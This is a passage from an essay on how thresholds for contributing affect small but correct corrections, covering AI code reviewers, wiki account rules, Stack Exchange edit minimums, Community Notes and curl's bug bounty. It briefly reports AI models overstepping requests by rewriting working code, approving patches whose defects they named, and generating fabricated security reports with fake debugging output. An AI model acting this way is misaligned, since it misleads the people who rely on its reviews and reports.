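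In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen found a similar tendency in ordinary software. One of their categories of wrong rejection is the "performance nitpick", where a model rejects a correct program as inefficient although nobody had asked for efficiency. The remark about efficiency may be true, but treating it as a reason to reject the program makes it a false alarm, much as when a debate critic presents a harmless slip as fatal.

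*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models. When asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original study. Even after an audit of the labels, 79 programs labelled correct turned out to contain real defects, so some apparent false alarms were true findings. With corrected labels, the rejection rate was 5.9%, or 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict.

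If a team submits 100 programs and ten are buggy, then at the rates Farrag reports, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections and provide about nine fixes that pass the tests. Most teams would probably accept the extra rejections in exchange for the fixes.

A reviewer can also describe a serious bug and still approve the code. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The study didn't establish why. If the model treated those defects as too minor to block the patch, it misjudged their severity, and a filter that relied on its judgement would have hidden them from the reader.

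Even a correct minor comment can do harm if somebody acts on it badly. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a reviewer that asked for missing tests on a working bug fix. A weaker AI model added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. In another case, a reviewer pointed out a memory leak, a doubled full stop and some unused code. The weaker model changed four lines and broke nothing when it was given a short summary, but when it was given the full explanation it changed 113 lines, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 of 17 to 8.

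OpenAI's rule accounts for the time needed to check a true finding, but not for the harm that acting on it can do. Such harm was rare in Imbue's experiments. The reviewer raised issues in eight of 15 fixes that had passed every test, and acting on those issues made one fix worse. Letting the weaker model skip anything it wasn't confident about prevented the worst failures, and the reviewer could still report small problems.

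## What happened when wikis, rating systems and flagging systems raised the bar?

Comments that an AI reviewer withholds are hard to count, but wikis keep dated records of their edits. Some wikis let anyone edit until a particular day and then began to require an account, so researchers can compare the edits made in the weeks before and after the change.

### 136 wikis begin to require accounts

Hill and Shaw studied wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), where volunteers write about subjects such as video games, television series and food. In 2012 the company's staff gave them a list of 181 wikis that had started requiring accounts to edit, with their administrators' agreement. Hill and Shaw excluded wikis that were too new, had too little activity or had no unregistered editors before the change, which left 136.

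They counted each wiki's activity for eight weeks before and eight weeks after the change. Because a wiki may already be growing or shrinking, they fitted a separate curve to each one's trend and estimated how far activity jumped or dropped at the moment of the change. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki. Reverting an edit restores the page to its earlier state, which is how wikis usually deal with vandalism.

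| Weekly activity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that somebody later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting text, in "word revisions" | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The requirement kept out most of the bad edits. If reverted edits count as bad and the rest as good, the share of good edits rose from 93% to 98%. But the typical wiki lost 208 good edits a week to avoid 34 bad ones, or about six good edits for each bad one. Hill and Shaw consider this a poor trade, because undoing damage usually takes less work than writing something worth keeping. Good edits could plausibly have fallen by as little as 21% or as much as 45%. The gain in new accounts is much less certain, and it is not statistically significant if the largest wikis are left out.

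Unreverted edits by people who already had accounts also fell, by about 37%, although these people had no new form to fill in. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that unregistered edits, even poor ones, draw regular editors to a page, where they improve other things. Some of the missing edits were probably repairs that were no longer needed, but on a typical wiki these can account for at most 34 of the 208 missing edits, since each repair undoes at least one bad edit. The formula for the participation threshold leaves out this kind of loss because it treats each reporter as acting alone.

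The study has no comparison group, and the administrators chose when to act. If they acted during a burst of attention that brought in both vandals and enthusiasts, activity might have dropped soon anyway, and the fitted curves would remove only part of that effect. The results also varied a great deal between wikis, with unreverted edits falling on 86 and rising on 50.

### Were the lost edits small?

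The count of unreverted edits can't show what happened to small corrections, because it treats a corrected typo and a long new section as equal. The measure of lasting text heavily favors long additions. It gives each added word one point for every later version of the page in which the word survives, up to seven. A corrected year scores at most 7, while a new paragraph of 200 words can score 1,400.

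Neither measure isolates small corrections, but comparing them gives a hint about which edits were lost. The typical wiki gained about 204 word revisions per unreverted edit before the change and about 172 afterwards. If the account requirement had mainly stopped people from fixing typos, that average should have risen, but it fell. The lost edits averaged about 268 word revisions, equivalent to 38 words that survived all seven versions.

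This rough calculation uses two separate estimates whose margins of error overlap, so the average may not have changed. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that small corrections disappeared first. The formula predicts that an equal burden on everyone will stop the people who gain least from contributing, and on a fan wiki, how much people gain may have little to do with how much they write. Someone willing to add a paragraph about a television episode may care no more about it than the reader at the bridge cares about 1975.

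English Wikipedia administrators can restrict editing of a page to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) matched 24,154 articles protected at an editor's request with similar articles for which administrators refused protection. Protection lowered the quality of weak articles and raised that of strong ones, mostly by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The effects probably differed because weak articles have more to gain from passing contributors and strong ones have more to lose. But here too, the measure of quality overlooks small corrections. It came from software that scores features such as length, headings and references, so correcting the date of the bridge would not change an article's score.

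### A delay after the edit

Several Wikipedia editions chose to control untrusted contributors differently. They let anyone edit without an account, but hold edits from unregistered people and newcomers until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, most readers see the last approved version. The reader at the bridge could change the year and close the tab as quickly as before, and most of the added work falls on the volunteer who checks her edit.

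Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, followed 17 editions, including the German, Russian and Turkish ones, for a year before and a year after they adopted this system. They expressed each change in standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures, so that small editions counted as much as large ones.

The system hid bad edits very effectively. Publicly visible edits that were later reverted fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall and by 1.78 among unregistered editors. Total edits by unregistered editors also fell, by 0.63 standard deviations. Newly registered editors made about as many edits as before, and the estimated fall across all editors was too small to distinguish from chance. Newcomers became only very slightly less likely to return.

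Tran and colleagues describe the effects on participation as moderate at most. The fall among unregistered editors looks real, because its p-value of 0.003 is below the stricter cutoff of 0.00625 that they used to account for making many comparisons, although they say it fails that test. They could easily have missed smaller effects, since their method could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

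The percentage equivalent of a fall of 0.63 standard deviations depends on how much an edition's monthly edits normally vary. If they typically varied by 20% around their average, the fall would be about 13%, well below the 34% on Wikia. The gap would be narrower on an edition whose edits varied more.

Timing is one plausible explanation for the gap. An account requirement adds work before a contributor can do anything, while a review delay adds no work and only takes away whatever satisfaction she would have had from seeing her correction appear at once. Someone who just wants to fix a date may not notice the delay.

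*Value of IP Editing* describes an experiment on Wikipedia that supports this explanation. A Wikimedia Foundation researcher asked unregistered people to create an account before editing but let them decline. Registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. When the request made it clearer that people could continue without an account, productivity still fell by 15%.

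Wikia and the 17 editions are harder to compare, because Wikia's wikis were mostly fan projects and the two studies used different measures and periods. The delay also varied greatly between editions. When Tran and colleagues wrote, volunteers reviewed half of unregistered edits on German Wikipedia within about two hours, while the median on Russian Wikipedia was more than 13 days. An average across editions could hide a serious loss where the queue is long. The system also doesn't notify contributors when volunteers accept or reject their edits, so someone whose correction waits two weeks may conclude that it failed.

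Reviewing also takes a lot of volunteer time. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 people with review rights, compared with about 2,400 on the Russian edition. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new deployments of the software in 2017, partly because configuring and maintaining it took staff time.

### Two Wikipedias that banned unregistered editing

Portuguese Wikipedia made accounts compulsory in October 2020 after a community vote. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* compares the next three quarters with the same quarters a year earlier. In the table, "surviving edits" are edits by humans, excluding reverts, that nobody reverted within 48 hours.

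| Change from a year earlier | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | +20% | +26% | 0% |
| Edits reverted within 48 hours | −47% | −44% | −47% |
| Blocks of users | −86% | −79% | −76% |
| Surviving edits, all pages | −1% | +2% | +6% |
| Surviving edits, content pages | −3% | −7% | +1% |

This is a much better result than Hill and Shaw's wikis had. Vandalism fell about as much as anyone could hope, and few or no good edits were lost. Of 19 editors who answered a survey, 14 supported the ban. One reported that administrators had begun unlocking long-protected articles, so newcomers with accounts could edit more pages than before.

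Bayer, in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, notes that the Foundation's method was simpler than Hill and Shaw's. Comparing one year with the next can mislead when other things are changing. Across all Wikipedias, the Foundation's measure of activity rose by 13.5% in the first of these quarters. If the Portuguese edition would otherwise have grown at that rate, its 1% fall left it about 13% below where it would have been. The Foundation tried to forecast what would have happened without the ban and found no statistically clear loss, but it called the effect on edits unclear.

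Some edits also moved to registered accounts. The number of active registered editors rose by between 66% and 98%, partly because people who had accounts but seldom used them began to log in. Because these people had already registered, the ban on unregistered editing did not stop their corrections.

Volunteers disagreed about what Portuguese Wikipedia had lost by banning unregistered editing. In the discussion under Niharika's *Track metrics on Portuguese Wikipedia relating to IP-editing turn off* (2020), one estimated that unregistered people had made about 1,700 edits a day before the ban. New account holders made about 700 more edits a day after it, so he put the net loss at about 1,000 a day. Software had classed about 18% of edits as damaging before the ban and 7% after it, which suggested to him that the lost edits were worse than those that remained.

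Another volunteer replied that the same percentages could describe a large loss of good work:

| Edits a day | Damaging | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 250 | 750 |
| Kept | 50 | 650 |

In this example, the ban would have stopped more than half of the good edits, while the share of damaging ones fell just as the first volunteer had found. The numbers are invented to fit the percentages, so they show only what was possible. But the software tends to rate unregistered editors too harshly, and correcting for that would make the blocked edits look better.

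From October 2021 to April 2022, Persian Wikipedia tried banning people from editing articles, but not other pages, without logging in. The community had requested the ban on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, saying that its volunteers could no longer keep up with vandalism. *Measure impact of requiring login to edit articles on Persian Wikipedia* compares the week before the ban with a week about two months later. Reverts fell from 5,555 to 3,031. Surviving edits by humans fell by nearly a fifth, from 35,796 to 29,085, and the number of new accounts hardly changed.

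The Persian edition thus lost about 6,700 surviving edits a week, while reverts fell by about 2,500. A notice invited unregistered people to suggest changes on an article's discussion page instead, but few did. One participant concluded that these people "just gave up on editing altogether". The evidence comes from two single weeks, though, and the same participant noticed that reverts had started to fall a week or two before the ban.

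Nobody has established why the Portuguese ban went better. One suggestion is that the Portuguese edition's edit button led straight to the log-in page, with a banner explaining the rule. The Persian edition also displayed a message, so the difference in design may have been too small to matter.

In November 2025, English and Spanish Wikipedia and two sister projects introduced temporary accounts, which the software creates for people who edit without logging in. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compares the 30 days before the change with 30 days after and reports no significant change in the number of edits or registrations. Having an account apparently deters few people when it takes no effort to create. Unregistered editors had previously appeared under their internet addresses, so this comparison doesn't test what happens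 when people lose complete anonymity.

### Six characters or nothing

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can only suggest edits to other people's posts, and a suggestion normally has to change at least six characters. Correcting 1957 to 1975 changes only two, so the site would reject the suggestion however certain the reader was.

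The rule is meant to save reviewers' time. Several reviewers may have to look at each suggested edit, and an edit that removes a stray comma takes up a place in the queue just as a rewritten answer does. The minimum also encourages contributors to fix everything else wrong with a post at the same time. One suggestion that corrects five typos in a post is clearly better for reviewers than five separate ones.

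The difficulty arises when a post has only one error. In April 2011, a user commenting under *Change this behavior to allow for spelling corrections and the like* complained about the trouble of changing "Irak" to "Iraq". On sites about programming and mathematics, the number of characters changed is a poor guide to an error's severity, because a single character can decide whether a command runs or a formula is true. Changing a 0 to a 1 may be the most valuable edit anyone could make to an answer.

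Contributors can get past the rule by adding needless changes, which gives reviewers more to read. A question on the network's Raspberry Pi site, *how did the editor get around the six character limit*, is about someone who needed to correct one dash in some code. Reviewers had rejected an earlier suggestion and asked for no padding. A more privileged user then made the correction by changing two characters.

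Users with 2,000 points are exempt from the minimum because their edits need no approval. The exemption fits the rule's purpose, but it leaves the burden on newcomers, as reputation rules on bug bounty platforms also do. Some newcomers give up. In 2013 one user described trying to fix a question's formatting to make it easier to read, then abandoning the edit because of the minimum. There is no good estimate of how often this happens, and one defender of the rule admitted having no data on whether it kept out bad edits. Another user proposed replacing the block with a warning that the edit looked like a nitpick, so that contributors could still submit it when a single character mattered.

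### Notes that wait for a verdict

Most Community Notes never reach the public, mainly because there are too few raters to judge them all.

A note needs support from raters with opposing viewpoints, so no fixed number of favourable votes is enough. The scoring software estimates each rater's political position from their past ratings. If nearly all of a note's support comes from one side, the software attributes the support to shared politics and holds the note back. As R Street Institute explains, a note can collect dozens of ratings, most of them positive, and still fail. It then stays in the same "needs more ratings" category as notes that hardly anyone has looked at.

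R Street Institute examined the notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including those by 24 AI accounts:

| | Human writers | AI writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 392,451 | 31,464 |
| Share shown to the public | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Share shown, among notes with a final verdict | 68.5% | 88.8% |

These figures imply that only about 13% of human notes and 20% of AI notes ever received a verdict. Most notes that receive a verdict do appear, so writing a good note is not the main obstacle. The waiting human notes may not deserve to appear at the same 68.5% rate, though, because raters choose what to rate and may pass over notes that are dull, doubtful or about something unimportant.

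A small correction is likely to do badly here even if it is true. Few people will bother to rate a note about the year a bridge opened, so the note may never get a verdict. If it does, raters can reject it as unnecessary, which was their most common criticism of AI notes. The crowd therefore sets a minimum severity for corrections, and a writer can't know in advance what it is.

AI writers went from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026, and by March they accounted for 12.7% of the monthly total. Human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, so there is no sign that AI writers drove people away. The median time to a verdict was similar, at 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. AI notes did especially well on political posts, where 15.8% of them appeared, compared with 5.7% of human notes.

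The R Street Institute estimates that directing raters' scarce attention to writers whose notes usually succeed could nearly double the number of corrections users see. This would probably help overall accuracy, but it would push a newcomer with one good correction further down the queue.

### Penalties for bad flags

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers misuse of flagging. It lets a platform suspend notices only from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, so it does not affect most occasional reporters. The act's preamble describes a notice as manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see, without any substantive analysis, that it has no basis.

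The platform must consider how many baseless notices a person has sent and what share they make up of all that person's notices. Ten out of 200 count for much less than ten out of 12. It must also consider how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. In the earlier formula, the penalty for one honest mistake is therefore close to zero, so a reporter who isn't sure of her case has little to fear.

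The rule is weaker against organised groups, because a thousand people who each send one baseless notice are not frequent offenders. A suspended person can also try again under another identity, since a notice usually needs only a name and an e-mail address. The act covers notices about illegal content and gives no special protection to someone who reports an ordinary factual error.

The effort of reporting can deter people even when they face no penalty. In *Decentralizing Content Moderation*, Chang, Segura and Zhang (2024) model a post that does harm h to one person and has value v to its author. Removing the post is right if h > v. Flagging it takes effort c, and the platform then removes it with probability p. The harmed person flags the post only if ph > c, so h must exceed c/p. If c is 0.1 and half of all flags succeed, harms below 0.2 go unreported, even when the post is worth nothing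 to its author.

Making flagging harder also prevents some wrongful removals, because people who flag a post ignore its value to others. A simple case illustrates the tradeoff. The platform grants every removal request, and a post's harm and value are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The figures are average losses per post.

| Cost of a flag | Loss from wrongful removals | Loss from missing flags | Effort spent on flagging | Total loss |
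|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.001 | 0.160 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.250 | 0.292 |

When the effort of flagging is set at 0.2, the missing flags do very little damage because each concerns a small harm, and wrongful removals fall by half. But the people who still flag spend more effort than the better decisions are worth, so total loss is lowest when flagging takes no effort. If flaggers instead paid money that somebody else received, it would not be wasted, and the highest of these three levels would do best. The model also leaves out the platform's work in reading flags, which would favour a higher level.

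Chang and colleagues compare flagging with three other procedures. Letting a post's author respond with a counter-notice produces the least loss from wrongful removals, because authors who value their posts use it. A vote among users produces the least loss from harmful posts that stay up, although it doesn't account for how strongly each person feels. Leaving the decision entirely to the platform burdens users the least but leads to more of both errors.

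A counter-notice can deter people with small complaints. If the post's author contests the flag, the harmed person has to make the same effort again to continue, so she starts only if ph > 2c. With the same numbers as before, the smallest harm worth reporting rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for any post that its author would defend.

Chang and colleagues show that an unlimited exchange of notices, which continues until one side gives up, could in theory remove exactly the right posts, because the person with more at stake holds out longer. They compare this process to Wikipedia's discussion pages, and note that the effort spent arguing may outweigh the benefit of better decisions. When they count users' effort as well as errors, the best procedure is to decide immediately, with no effort from users, based on the average harm and value of such content, as a spam filter does.

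The model concerns conflicts of interest and assumes that the platform rules at random, with the same odds for every complaint. In a dispute over a fact, though, evidence should raise the chance of success for whoever is right. Persistence still matters if nobody checks the evidence. An editor who has written most of the article on the bridge may be willing to defend 1957 through several rounds of argument, while the reader who knows that the plaque says 1975 would probably stop after the first.

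## What happened when bug bounties tightened their entry rules?

A bug bounty can discourage reports by making them more work to submit or by paying less for them. A wiki that starts requiring accounts can only add work, because it never paid its contributors. In 2026 several bounties added work, cut payments, or did both, after AI tools had made it almost effortless to write a plausible security report.

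The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs inside phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, says in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. He and a few other maintainers assess every security report and grade vulnerabilities LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH or CRITICAL. They treat anything below LOW as "just a bug", as he explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, and fix it without a security announcement.

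### Why curl stopped paying

The bounty began on HackerOne in April 2019 and had received 415 reports by about the end of 2023. Of these, 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and another 77 (19%) were mostly about ordinary bugs. The other two-thirds were neither, but Stenberg could usually dismiss them quickly.

AI made bad reports slower to dismiss. In December 2023, a neat report with a proposed fix described a memory error in curl's WebSocket code. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, and spent part of the day questioning the reporter before he closed the case. *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier's (2026) article about a talk by Stenberg, describes a May 2025 report that included output from a fake debugging session for a function that did not exist in curl.

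In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and the share that the team confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5%. The team went from reading fewer than seven reports for each vulnerability it found to reading more than 20.

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the reason. The bounty offered $500 for a LOW vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a CRITICAL one. He called the top prize a "pipe dream" that led people to label every report critical. curl's list of past vulnerabilities supports him. The bounty never paid the top prize, because the only two CRITICAL vulnerabilities on the list date from 2000 and 2013, before the bounty began. Its recent awards were $2,540 for MEDIUM and $4,660 for HIGH.

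Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, first tried milder measures than ending the bug bounty. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Ridiculing bad reports in public helped a little. He decided against charging people to submit reports, and on 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for them. By then, the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

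Bounty money can't be the whole explanation for the flood of reports, though. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the others' report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. An audience member at Stenberg's talk described a 600% rise in reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

The bounty had also never paid for ordinary bugs. In 2022, for example, somebody reported that a malicious server could make curl run in an endless loop. The maintainers fixed the bug but decided it wasn't a vulnerability, because programs that use curl already have to cope with transfers that never end. The reporter, who had money at stake, disagreed. But people who knew from the start that a bug was harmless had no reward to lose when the bounty ended.

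### Reports fell, then doubled

| Period | Reward | Where people sent reports | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to about the end of 2023 | Yes | HackerOne | 415 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Lower | Unclear |
| Spring 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

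When curl ended the rewards, it also moved its security inbox from HackerOne to GitHub. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Eight days later, he wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026) that reports had fallen, perhaps only because of the move, and that "AI slop" (careless machine-written reports) had already reached the new inbox. By the end of the month, the flow had largely stopped.

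GitHub's reporting system lacked features the curl team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so the team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. It then received more reports than ever, and they were much better, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *High-Quality Chaos*. In the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2025, the team had confirmed fewer than five vulnerabilities. In the spring, it received about 200 reports in the same length of time and confirmed about 30 vulnerabilities, at least six times as many.

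By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were now worth reading, but there were too many for a small team. Stenberg spent almost all his working time checking them, writing fixes and drafting announcements, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

### Money, tools or platform?

The fall in February is weak evidence about the effect of money, because curl changed the reward and the platform at the same time. Some people may have lost interest without a reward, while others may not have noticed the new address. One month is also a very short period for a comparison.

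Comparing 2025 with the spring of 2026 is more useful because curl used HackerOne in both periods. Reports doubled after the reward ended, so people evidently didn't need it to file. It's also hard to attribute the better quality to the platform, since the bad reports of 2025 came through it too. When somebody asked what curl had changed in March, Stenberg (username bagder) replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

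Other projects' experience supports Stenberg. Contributors to more than two dozen of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. He calls this an unscientific poll, and people flooded with reports were probably keener to answer. But so many projects are very unlikely to have all just ended a bounty.

Good AI-assisted reports had also begun to arrive while curl was still paying bounties. In mid-December 2025, Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* (2025) that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The next week's edition (2025) describes twelve HackerOne submissions, none of which the team had confirmed, and a stream of good reports, some sent by email.

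In the earlier formula, better tools raise the chance that a report is right and reduce the effort of producing it. Suppose a researcher values her time at $40 an hour and once needed ten hours to find and document a LOW bug. If a $500 reward was certain, she came out $100 ahead. If an AI tool cuts the work to half an hour, reporting the same bug without a reward costs her only $20 of time, and she will file if public credit is worth more than that to her.

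Removing the reward may still have helped keep the worst reports away. Stenberg writes in *A gold ceremony to remember* that careless reports to curl had practically disappeared by the autumn. GitHub still pays bounties for flaws in its own service, and in July it gave low-effort and AI-generated reports as a reason for restricting who could file. Its reporters had access to the same improved tools as curl's, so the money may have kept weak reports coming. The comparison is rough, because GitHub is a different kind of target and was describing a problem that had built up over the past year.

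Nobody knows how many reports curl would have received in 2026 if it had kept paying. If ending the bounty halved the number, better tools must have quadrupled it to produce the doubling that Stenberg saw. Some skilled people who had worked for the money may have left unnoticed because so many others arrived.

### More minor findings than ever

The vulnerabilities that unpaid reporters found were mostly minor. In June 2026, curl published a record 18 vulnerabilities in one release. Stenberg's *Release presentation* lists 14 as LOW and four as MEDIUM. At the old rates of $500 for LOW and $2,540 for MEDIUM, the finders would have earned about $17,000. The bounty program had paid only about six times that amount in total over nearly seven years.

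The next record came in October, with 24 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg in *curl 8.23.0*. One was rated HIGH, the first since October 2023. It could have let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's computer, although a crash was more likely. Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning tool and reported it in September. A salaried researcher testing an employer's product doesn't depend on a bounty, so this case is weak evidence of what an independent researcher would do.

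By the autumn of 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and about 43% of all reports were "just a bug". In the first years of the bounty, that share was 19%, or roughly 16 reports a year. At one report a day, 43% is about 157 a year. The number of small, correct reports thus grew almost tenfold after curl stopped paying, because small faults had become so easy to find.

Scanning tools produce a similar mixture. The curl team confirmed five of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities, all rated LOW, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one as LOW, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three, which concerned behaviour already described in curl's documentation. The scan also reported about 20 other bugs, with barely any false alarms.

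Precision depends on what the overseer counts as correct. Only 11% of the 45 findings were correct as vulnerability reports, but at least 91% were correct as reports of something worth fixing.

Besides money, researchers may want a small bug called a vulnerability because each recognised vulnerability receives a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that they can cite as an achievement. In December 2025 curl fixed a fault that could make it accept the wrong security certificate for a site whose name begins with a dot. The internet's normal address system doesn't allow such names, so an attack would need several unlikely conditions. Stenberg's team decided that the risk was lower than LOW and refused to issue a CVE number.

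The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl to explain its position in February, May and June, and then agreed with curl. The reporter filed the report while curl still paid bounties, so the hope of a reward may have been part of the motive at first. But the appeal continued for more than four months after curl stopped paying, and long after users had the fix.

The maintainers' reluctance is easier to understand given how much work a CVE number creates. Security teams around the world have to check whether their copy of curl has the fault, and many then install an update. If nobody is likely to trigger the fault, this work can be a greater burden than the fault itself. Stenberg considered dismissing every LOW vulnerability, but someone who finds a real one can appeal and get a number elsewhere. He now intends to reject more of the reports that depend on combinations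 of settings nobody would use.

### Moving small reports into the open

In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest. Customers with paid support contracts were exempt. The public tracker for ordinary bugs stayed open, so other people could report a harmless bug at once but had to wait until August to report a dangerous vulnerability. This reversed the usual effect of a participation threshold, which is to keep out minor corrections. A report delayed by a month isn't lost, but some reporters may not have come back.

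Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in its public tracker. Only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will help. Anyone can now argue that a bug is harmless or propose a fix. But attackers can also read the reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a weakness before users receive the corrected version.

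The rule works only if reporters can roughly judge severity. Stenberg sees little danger that they will publish a serious flaw by mistake, because researchers almost never understate their findings. Reporters who are unsure can still start on HackerOne. If the team rates the flaw LOW or MEDIUM, it closes the report and asks the reporter to file it again on GitHub. This extra step takes little time and applies only to less severe flaws, but many people could face it, since more than 90% of past submissions fell below HIGH.

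Under its current policy, curl's team now closes a LOW or MEDIUM report without action if the flaw affects only releases more than three years old. The policy also lists faults that the team generally doesn't regard as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks and most crashes. People can still report these as bugs, and the team can fix them without assigning a CVE number.

### Proof, reputation and lower prices

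Programmes that continued to pay changed their rules in other ways. Under Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (March 2026), Firefox's bounty, the oldest still running, pays only for reports that include a simple test case reproducing the flaw. Mozilla still accepts reports with no credible evidence but gives them much lower priority. A minor flaw can therefore still earn a reward, but only if the reporter can reproduce it.

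Mozilla also gave its own automated tools seven days to find a new flaw before an outsider can claim it. This rule affects bugs that are easy to find, whether or not they are severe. An outside report of such a bug helps Mozilla little if its own tools would have found it within the week. Another change limited Mozilla's highest reward to attacks that gain control of Firefox's most privileged process, which reduced the rewards for some serious flaws but not for minor ones.

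In May, GitHub began requiring reports to include a working demonstration that a flaw has a concrete effect on security. It now treats reports that only describe what an attacker might do as incomplete. If a finding has no significant security impact but still leads GitHub to change its code or documentation, GitHub gives the reporter branded merchandise instead of money. Such findings are close to the definition of a small correction, and GitHub still accepts them.

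Some true reports can harm the sender. GitHub publishes a list of findings it won't consider, such as missing security headers with no demonstrated attack. It closes reports of these as "Not Applicable", which may lower the sender's reputation on HackerOne. A newcomer who correctly reports a missing header but hasn't read the list could end up worse off than if she had not reported it.

In July GitHub set fixed prices and created a better-paid "VIP" tier, open by invitation to researchers with enough successful findings.

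| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify for VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

A critical finding pays 40 times as much as a low-severity one in the public programme, but it counts only seven times as much towards VIP status. Someone who regularly finds low-severity flaws would earn $250 for each of the first seven and could then earn $1,000 for each later one, while someone who finds one by chance and never returns gets $250.

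At these prices, requiring the same standard of proof for every flaw will discourage minor reports first. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that GitHub will accept her finding and values her time at $60 an hour. A low-severity flaw has an expected payout of $200, which covers three hours and twenty minutes of finding it and building a demonstration. The expected payout for a critical flaw covers 133 hours, 40 times as long, but demonstrating a minor flaw is not 40 times quicker.

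GitHub also requires a minimum "signal", a HackerOne score based on the quality of a person's earlier reports. Researchers below the minimum can submit up to four initial reports. This limit doesn't affect someone with one finding, but a beginner with several may save her four reports for the larger ones, as with Immunefi's daily limit, although a small finding that is certainly right would be a safer way to start a good record.

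Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, also introduced a reputation requirement in 2026. Such a rule filters reports by the sender's reputation, so it can turn away an unknown person who found a severe flaw while admitting an established researcher who found a trivial one. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, paused the same year, which removed a source of payment for both severe and minor flaws.

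| Rule introduced in 2026 | Effect on a minor but valid report |
|---|---|
| curl ends its rewards | Accepted but unpaid |
| curl closes its vulnerability form for July | Excluded for a month if it concerns a vulnerability, accepted if it concerns an ordinary bug |
| Mozilla requires a reproducible test case | Unpaid without the test case |
| GitHub gives merchandise for low-risk findings | Accepted but unpaid |
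| GitHub sets fixed prices | Paid $250, a quarter of the VIP rate |
| Node.js requires a reputation | Depends on the reporter's record |
| The Internet Bug Bounty pauses | Unpaid by the fund |

GitHub expects serious researchers to get faster replies as the queue shrinks. Its announcements don't include the number of valid reports the new rules turned away.

### Older evidence on who stays away

Most research on bounty hunters predates the flood of AI reports, so it describes people who did more of the work by hand. Sridhar and Ng's 2021 analysis of HackerOne data estimated that a 10% larger bounty brings in only about 1–2% more reports. If that held for larger changes, halving a bounty would reduce reports by about 7–13%. The estimate covers only programmes that pay, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a programme stops paying. It also doesn't separate small findings from large ones,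 and a cut from $500 to $250 may matter more to someone whose work is already barely worth the effort.

Bug hunters themselves say money matters more. In surveys and interviews Akgul and colleagues published in 2023, they named rewards and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as one of the least important. Both findings can be true if money attracts people to bug hunting in general but modest changes in rewards don't alter how much they do. If reputation matters little to hunters, requiring them to build one before they can file reports is mainly a burden. Merchandise and public credit would also be weak substitutes for pay, although the reports curl received in 2026 suggest that credit is enough once the work takes little effort.

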